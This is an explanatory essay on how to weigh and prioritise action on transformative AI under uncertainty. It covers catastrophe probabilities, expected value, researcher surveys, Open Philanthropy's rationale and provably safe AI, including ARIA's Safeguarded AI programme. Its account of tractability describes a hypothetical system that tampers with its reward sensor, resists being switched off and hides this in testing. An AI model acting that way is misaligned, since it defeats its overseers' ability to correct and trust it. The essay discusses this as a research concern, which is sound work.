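# Acting on transformative AI without certainty: whether near-certain success is attainable, and how to set priorities if it is not

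## Three kinds of certainty, and what each is needed for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Several leading companies say they intend to build something even more powerful. Some researchers expect the attempt to cause human extinction, others expect it to eliminate most disease, and many think both outcomes are possible. Governments, companies and funders have to act while this disagreement lasts. Much of the argument over what they should do is about how sure anyone can be that a course of action will turn out well, and how sure they need to be before taking it.

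"Nobody knows" can mean that nobody knows whether transformative AI will come, whether it would do harm, or whether any remedy would work. The argument easily goes wrong because people can respond to a different claim from the one that was made.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted a term for AI's effects on the world, regardless of how closely a machine resembles a human mind. He compared those effects to the industrial revolution, but because that comparison leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It can do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing the technology that drives such a transition. It can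 do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it can be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that readers tended to picture too small a change, partly because people talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much more modest shift. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

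Other writers define transformative AI differently. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts AI as transformative if it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, which would leave out a surveillance technology that remade politics but took few jobs. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes three levels of transformation. At every level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by then. One of the paper's examples is nuclear weapons, which have few economic uses but permanently altered relations between great powers. Irreversibility is a large part of why certainty matters so much in this field, since people may be unable to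 correct their mistakes.

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. The term describes what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world. A superintelligence would very probably be transformative, but a transformative system need not be superintelligent. Karnofsky imagined one that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up research enormously, but is poor at much else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without even reaching human-level ability across the board.

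### Arrival, harm and remedy

A person can be confident that transformative AI will arrive and matter, that it will cause a catastrophe, or that a plan for it will succeed. They can be sure of one of these and unsure of another.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, is unsure when it will arrive. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but says it would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It has few doubts about the harm, and its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively.

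Members of the same institute are much less confident about the remedy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if it came into force today, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

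The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has held a third combination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his estimate, at 95 per cent confidence, that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away. He was far from sure either way about harm. Scher and colleagues quote him in 2023 giving a 20 per cent probability that things turn out catastrophically.

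Schools of thought divide along these lines. Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements into three doctrines. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect superintelligence soon and expect humanity to lose control of it. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect it just as soon, but think that its operators will keep control and that whoever builds it first will overpower everyone else. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work and think it may concentrate wealth and power, but don't expect it to cause extinction or upset the military balance. Some in the dominance camp want a coalition of democracies to win the race and then negotiate from strength. They do not generally predict with confidence that the coalition will win. They think racing offers the best odds of any available plan, which could be true even if those odds are poor.

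Statements about harm usually depend on a condition, such as "if anyone builds it" or "if governments do nothing". Someone who thinks superintelligence is a remote prospect can therefore still agree with MIRI about what would follow from building it. Confidence in a plan also depends on a condition. A treaty might work if states adopted and kept it, but still have a poor chance of success because they probably won't.

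### Degrees of belief

We have no record of past superintelligences from which to count how many ended badly, so when Bengio says 20 per cent he is reporting a degree of belief, meaning how strongly he expects the outcome given what he knows. In betting terms, a person who believes something to degree 20 per cent should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made a mistake in arithmetic, but each person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. For example, anyone who gives the arrival of superintelligence 50 per cent, and catastrophe 20 per cent if it arrives, is committed to a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives and causes a catastrophe.

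The catastrophe probability, or "p(doom)", is the chance that developing AI ends in human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Published figures often concern something slightly different, and comparing them as if they all measured the same thing is a common error. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which might stop well short of extinction. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, looks ahead a few thousand years and counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people live much as they like.

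Their paper also shows where a catastrophe probability might come from. Humanity survives, on their account, if any one of four things happens: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban stops it, the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail, so one multiplies the chances of failure, each taken on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. A pessimist who gives every safeguard a 10 per cent chance of working gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Someone who gives each an even chance gets about 6 per cent. An optimist at 90 per cent for each gets one in ten thousand. None of these inputs is a measurement, and disagreements that look moderate at each step become enormous by the end. (There is also some chance that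 the model itself is wrong, which the multiplication leaves out.)

Near-certain success means a chance of avoiding catastrophe so high that the remaining risk is comparable to what societies tolerate from nuclear plants or aircraft. This standard is demanding, though it does not require zero risk, which no technology achieves. Scher and colleagues point out that societies routinely take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. By that comparison, the acceptable risk is somewhere below one in a thousand. Of the three people in the example above, only the optimist meets this standard.

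### Expected value

Deciding what to do requires knowing both how probable each outcome is and what is at stake in it. The usual way to combine the two is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a case where people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years of life, while a failed one would kill everybody at once. If the risk of failure is 50 per cent, launching gives an expected 700 years, against 40 for never launching. Launching gives the higher expectation until the risk reaches about 97 per cent.

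The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that an action can have the higher expected value even when it will probably end in disaster. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If success brought 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would fall to about 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, and this first version considers only two options, launching now or never launching. People also disagree about whether expected value is the right guide at all when one of the outcomes is extinction.

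### Plans and policies

A choice between now and never is a choice between fixed plans. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, including when new evidence comes in, and it can succeed more often than a fixed plan. Suppose a patient has an infection that is equally likely to be bacterial or fungal, and one drug cures only bacterial infections while another cures only fungal ones. Either drug, chosen in advance, succeeds half the time. If the doctor first runs a test that is right nine times in ten and prescribes accordingly, the same two drugs give a 90 per cent chance of a cure.

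Proposals for AI often have this form. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, call for a prohibition that should stay in place until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. That is a policy, if a very short one, since it names the evidence that would change the decision. (It does not say who would judge that the agreement had come about.)

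Showing that every fixed plan has a serious flaw does not rule out near-certain success, because a policy that switches between flawed plans may do better than any of them. But the doctor's test helps only because the result arrives while the patient is alive and the doctor acts on it. MIRI argues that many problems in controlling a superintelligence do not show up in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt that matters. If that is right, the most useful evidence comes too late. A responsive policy could achieve a good deal if weaker systems do reveal the problems early enough for developers to respond.

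### Attention, permission and prohibition

How much confidence is enough depends on the decision. Giving a risk attention and money requires the least, because a funder who turns out to be wrong has wasted some money and some people's time, and can stop. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority even though he described the timing of transformative AI as having "very high uncertainty"; he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at no less than 10 per cent. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, which they could do without agreeing on a probability.

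Permitting a system to be built or deployed, by contrast, requires confidence that the system itself is safe. Under the kind of licensing regime Cappelen and colleagues describe, a company may release a model only after an assessment of its dangerous capabilities. A regulator who wrongly refuses a licence loses the benefits of one product, at least for a time, but one who wrongly grants a licence may, in the worst case, have no chance to withdraw it. A 5 per cent chance that a system would cause disaster would be a strong reason to fund research into it, but a poor basis for approving it.

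Prohibition removes a whole class of systems, including any that would have been safe. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted uses both approval and prohibition, depending on the size of the training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Size is measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Runs below 10^22 operations are unrestricted, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are forbidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI, giving up the American lead, possibly leaking sensitive information, and harming industry. They grant that it would also open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk of such abuse is smaller than on the present course. They think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is ample reason to accept these downsides. Bostrom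 replies to arguments of this type that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that an earlier superintelligence might have saved some of them. Lifting a ban later would not help those who had already died.

A prohibition is also a plan that can fail. Someone convinced that superintelligence is dangerous may still doubt that a ban would hold, or fear that the most reckless developers would be the ones to evade it. Supporting a ban therefore requires a judgement about whether the ban would help as well as about the danger, whereas a research grant can rest on much weaker views about both.

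The disputes over all of these decisions involve two questions. The first is whether any policy for transformative AI could offer near-certain success. If none can, the second is how to set priorities among reducing the risk, pursuing the benefits, waiting for better evidence and working on other problems.

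## Whether a technology must be likely to matter before it is prioritised

A funder can take a risk seriously without thinking it likely, but still needs a reason to prioritise it over other risks. For AI, the usual reason is that a modest chance of very large effects is enough to justify the priority.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), a reply to five critics of a paper he had written for the journal *Futures*. He assigned a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, and held that this would have immense consequences for many things people care about. He concluded that the prospect deserves serious attention.

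Bostrom's critics disputed different parts of his argument. Ellen Jenkins agreed with the conclusion but doubted the probability, because most AI researchers were pursuing much smaller goals and many thought fully autonomous, conscious machines impossible. Bostrom answered that the probability can be substantial even if many people doubt it, especially when other researchers disagree with them. Steve Fuller accepted the probability but doubted the consequences, since he thought history depends on knowledge that large numbers of reasonably well-off people can use. Bostrom replied that AI programs would be very cheap to copy, and that even a few might invent things that changed everyone's lives.

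Bostrom made only modest claims for his conclusion. When Jerry Ravetz suggested that people should start drawing up "the lines of struggle", Bostrom objected that they understood too little to take sides. He left open whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the total risk humanity faces. Even if it raised the risk, he wrote, one would have to weigh that against the benefits and then ask whether slowing the technology would make it safer.

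Karnofsky wanted more than attention. When he set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for making AI risk a major priority in 2016, he planned to bet more senior staff time on it than on any other cause, and staff time was what the organisation was shortest of. He organised his case under importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether effort would achieve anything), and it comes down to five premises:

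1. There is a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years.
2. Its effects would be enormous, and could include a global catastrophe through misuse or accident.
3. A funder should go by expected value, so a low probability shrinks the stakes but doesn't cancel them.
4. Too few people are working on the risks.
5. Some useful work can begin now.

Karnofsky gave two estimates of the chance of arrival, "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". A single probability doesn't show how firmly its author holds it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just picked up an odd-looking one may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but ten tails in a row would change the second person's estimate far more. Karnofsky probably meant 10 per cent as his working judgement, which he called highly debatable, and 1 per cent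 as a lower bound that he expected to survive most objections.

A sceptical reader can rerun the argument with the floor of 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. (Karnofsky gave no such figure, though he thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall.) With a 10 per cent chance of arrival, the chance of extinction is 0.5 per cent, or 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. With a 1 per cent chance of arrival, it is 4 million expected deaths. Over 20 years, the first figure averages 2 million deaths a year, more than three times the toll of malaria, and the second averages 200,000, well below it. Karnofsky's claim that AI was an outlier in importance therefore depends on the 10 per cent figure, the less robust of his two numbers, unless one also counts the generations that extinction would prevent.

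Relying on expected value suits a funder that can support many projects and revise its decisions. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which most grants may come to nothing as long as a few succeed spectacularly. It could accept the risk of being wrong about AI because it had other grants, and it planned to review the decision after about a year. A body that has to stake most of its resources on one cause, or can't easily change course, has more reason to hesitate, even with the same estimates.

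Karnofsky's evidence that the field was neglected is now dated. In 2016 he could point to a few small organisations and one large private funder, Elon Musk, though he already worried that well-funded AI companies might end up doing everything he had in mind. Ten years later, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, hardly a day went by without a warning from someone in the industry (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). More public alarm doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, but anyone who repeats the 2016 argument needs to check whether the field is still neglected.

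For years his main doubt had been about tractability, because he thought AI would change so much before it became transformative that earlier safety research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because the technology might come within 20 years, soon enough that it might still resemble today's methods, and because researchers had shown him concrete problems to work on. One concerned systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward signal. A capable enough system might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then resist being switched off, and it might show no sign of this in testing. He also thought that paying for people to enter the field would be worthwhile even if their first projects failed.

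Karnofsky checked these views against other people's. His team asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but several likely sceptics declined, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the subject. The conversations are therefore weak support for his views, and he listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

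### What effort can change

Suppose threat A will certainly kill 1 million people, and threat B has a 1 per cent chance of killing 1 billion. B's expected death toll is 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million, ten times that of A. Anyone who refused to consider B because it probably won't happen would ignore the larger expected loss.

Now suppose a funder has enough money for one programme. Spending it on A would halve the deaths, saving 500,000 expected lives. Spending it on B would lower the probability of the danger from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, saving 100,000. The money should therefore go to A. B would match A only if the programme could lower the probability to 0.95 per cent. A danger need not be certain to deserve priority, but its priority depends on how much the money can reduce it as well as on its size and probability.

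An uncertain remedy is counted in the same way as an uncertain threat. A research project with a 10 per cent chance of halving B, and no effect otherwise, saves 0.1 × 5 million, or again 500,000, expected lives, so a funder can reasonably back it even knowing that it will probably fail.

The figures have to describe what the next grant would do, which is why neglectedness matters. If other donors have already paid for everything that halves A, and more money would save only another 10,000 people, B becomes the better choice even at 1 per cent. The next grant may also do harm, which Karnofsky thought would be easy here. He feared that publicity about AI risk would bring exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation, and would turn researchers against the whole subject. A programme that is equally likely to cut B by 1 per cent or raise it by the same amount has an expected benefit of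 zero, however large B is.

The comparison depends on what share of the danger a given effort would remove, which nobody has measured for AI. Estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, don't include it. Two people who both put that probability at 10 per cent can disagree completely about where to send money if one thinks research will solve the technical problems and the other thinks they are hopeless.

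### False alarms, rival risks, present harms and Mars

Past predictions of human-level machines have been wrong. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but a much weaker reason to reject an estimate that the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by a given date, because that estimate already implies that it probably won't.

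Past failures alone don't bring a technology's chance of success close to zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much they should count. After n trials without a success, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If each decade from 1956, when AI research got its name, to 2016 counts as a failed trial, the chance for the following decade is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. This isn't a forecast, because the rule initially assumes that every underlying rate of success is equally likely, which is optimistic for a technology that might have been impossible.

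Alarms about technology in general have a poor record too. Karnofsky observed that economic and technological progress had been highly beneficial despite frequent pessimism about particular inventions. That is a fair reason to start from a low estimate of harm, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because if a technology had caused extinction, no one would be here to observe it.

Another worry is that a hundred speculative dangers could claim the same treatment. If 1 per cent is enough for AI, a funder might have to answer everyone who can describe a catastrophe and attach a small number to it. Karnofsky's reply was that few candidates pass. He could think of no other development that was as likely to be as transformative over a similar period, with so large a gap between its best and worst outcomes. A rival would have to match AI on probability as well as on stakes, and then offer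 something useful to do. If several did, the sensible response would be to divide the money among them. (Chances of one in a billion are a harder matter, because there the imagined stakes do nearly all the work.)

The charge of neglecting present harms is more serious. Rakesh Kapoor, another of Bostrom's critics in 2003, asked what AI would do for the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom replied that this was too high a standard, because a new technology could be hugely valuable if it helped even slightly with one such problem. His reply answers the charge that AI is useless, but it doesn't show that a dollar spent on studying future AI does more good than a dollar spent on hunger. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports the same complaint within AI policy, where some advocates of responsible development regard talk of extinction as a diversion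 from lost jobs and misinformation.

The complaint succeeds when money would do more against the present and certain harm, as it would against A in the example of the two threats. The claim that malaria nets save more lives per dollar than AI research is the right kind of argument, and a defender of AI research has to answer it with an estimate of what the research would achieve. Saying only that malaria is real and superintelligence is hypothetical leaves out how much is at stake and what the money can do about it.

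In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars is a remote problem because nobody lives there, and there is little to work on because we don't know what a Martian city would be like. It would also build up slowly, so the settlers would see it coming and could deal with it themselves.

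The last point matters most. Karnofsky used similar reasoning to give lower priority to job losses from automation, which he expected to come gradually and leave time to respond. If loss of control over AI would also come gradually and leave room for correction, Ng's advice to wait is sound, even for a danger that is certain to arrive. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, his comparison fails. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a different comparison, to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there. Ng's point about remoteness was also easier to defend in 2015, when the systems that now worry people did not exist.

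### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

These objections all offer reasons for lowering the priority of AI risk. Some people instead treat ignorance itself as reassuring. The writer Scott Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He described it as arguing that because a situation is too uncertain for anyone to predict anything about it, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship heading for Earth, where no one would be comforted by having no idea what was about to happen.

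Cowen had written that extinction by AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other specific future one might imagine. This is true of specific futures, but it doesn't follow that extinction is improbable. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance. If humanity dies out in fifteen of them, each by a different route, the chance of extinction is 15 per cent. Perhaps only one of the hundred ends in extinction, but that claim needs evidence, and not knowing which future will happen isn't evidence for it.

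Our failure to understand these systems doesn't show that they will kill us, either. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He concluded only that people should be cautious. Whether such uncertain estimates can justify binding rules is a further dispute, since a regulator imposes its guesses on other people while a funder mostly risks its own money.

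### What researchers expect, and when

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

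Some of the questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when the organisers asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many answers depend on the phrasing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was even wider in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years. These dates support the claim that advanced AI may well arrive within decades, but very few claims more precise than that.

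The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Even so, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famously hard questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert also predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's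 own uncertainty.

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

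The familiar statement that researchers see "about a 10 per cent" chance of disaster is thus accurate for the median of the latest survey. Saying that they see a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying overstates the result, because the question also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power. The question also sets no deadline. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in early January 2024 that made the same mistake with the earlier figure, announcing a 5 per cent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". A reader who wanted to give every respondent's probability equal weight would use the mean, which is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high answers.

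Other people's 10 per cent estimates have become mixed up with this one. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the deadline by several years, to "this decade". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a third version, from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted. They gave a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years if no further safeguards appear, but they counted any event that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, which could be thousands of times smaller than extinction.

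The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered another event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, calls the institute's polling the best attempt its writers know of, and concludes that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's experts also gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

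Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts thinks that its sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Some insiders give far higher figures. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5 per cent before it began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period to 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg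 said 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate.

Koçak and colleagues examined the source of some of this disagreement by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, evidence about how AI systems fail could narrow the range of estimates.

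People with very different estimates can still agree that the subject deserves work. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. More of them expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent), so extinction was not their most common worry. They split almost evenly over which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower.

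## Whether an AI system could be proved safe

Testing can't show that an AI system is perfectly reliable, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that advanced AI is safe before anyone runs it, while others argue that the theory of computation makes such a proof impossible. Both sides can cite valid theorems, but those theorems are about different questions.

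### Proving that a small program works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or piece of hardware has a stated property. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It stores the first number, then goes through the rest one at a time, replacing the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. At the end it returns the stored number.

To verify the program, one first writes down what it should do. The list must contain at least one number (a precondition). The answer must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger (the postconditions). The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. Here, the stored number is always one of those examined so far, and none of those is larger. This is true at the start, when the program has examined only the first number. If it is true before the program examines another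 number, it is still true afterwards, because the program stores the new number if it is larger and otherwise keeps the old one. The program must reach the end of the list, because each step leaves one fewer number to examine. It has then examined every number, so its answer is correct.

This short argument covers every possible list, but it proves only that the program meets the postconditions. Suppose the programmer had required only that no number in the list be larger than the answer. A program that ignored the list and always returned the largest number the computer can store would provably satisfy that requirement.

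Software can do much of this work. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, checks code against the programmer's conditions, though users often have to supply the invariants. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that one checker for formal mathematics is only 300 lines of code. People can therefore trust a proof without trusting the person or machine that produced it.

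### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, based their plan on this difference between finding and checking. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let AI write software as long as the software comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any software without one. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same rule to drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI.

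They don't expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly, because their inner workings are too messy. Instead, AI would write conventional programs, or extract what a trained network has learned and turn it into code that people can verify. They concede that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code may already need to be about as intelligent as a human, and by then it could be too late.

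Their paper calls this approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. If a safety property can't be proved, it fails in some situation consistent with the assumptions, and a powerful hostile AI might find that situation. This is right for a computer that the assumptions describe completely. But if the assumptions describe the outside world only loosely, the failure may depend on something that can't actually happen, so the lack of a proof doesn't necessarily mean that the system is dangerous.

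Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. (Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell are among the co-authors.) They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
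- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their examples is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The world model relates sequences to disease, and the specification limits the risk that a sequence would help someone produce a pathogen. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk is below the limit. Without a world model, the verifier could only prove facts about the sequence itself, such as its absence from a list of banned sequences.

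All three components come in stronger and weaker versions. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can interpret, or a model that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. A specification might cover one narrow property or everything people could want in any context. The verifier might prove that failure is impossible, or only that its probability is below some figure. Nobody can predict people accurately, so the world model can include a range of things they might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, because it will include more attempts to defeat the safeguards.

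### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author, pursued the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he directed a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, reported that the programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether other AI systems were safe to use in sensitive areas such as transport and energy. Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024. By April 2025 the programme was funding nine teams to work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team that wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had held back from using such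 AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

The programme changed course as AI advanced. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He dropped a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, because he now expected general-purpose systems to acquire most of these skills anyway. His successor as director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the £18 million reserved for the specialised AI went to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that cybersecurity became the first application. The original plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme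 now tries to make society more resilient instead.

ARIA adds on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the project started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events proved this wrong. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as the grid, but the first-round projects will run to completion. In 2026 it invited proposals from teams to build and verify security-critical systems, and from others to try to break them. The programme ends in 2027.

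None of this shows that gatekeepers can't work. ARIA dropped them because AI was advancing faster than the programme and governments seemed unlikely to agree in time. It still aims to secure particular systems in a world where powerful AI is already widely available.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

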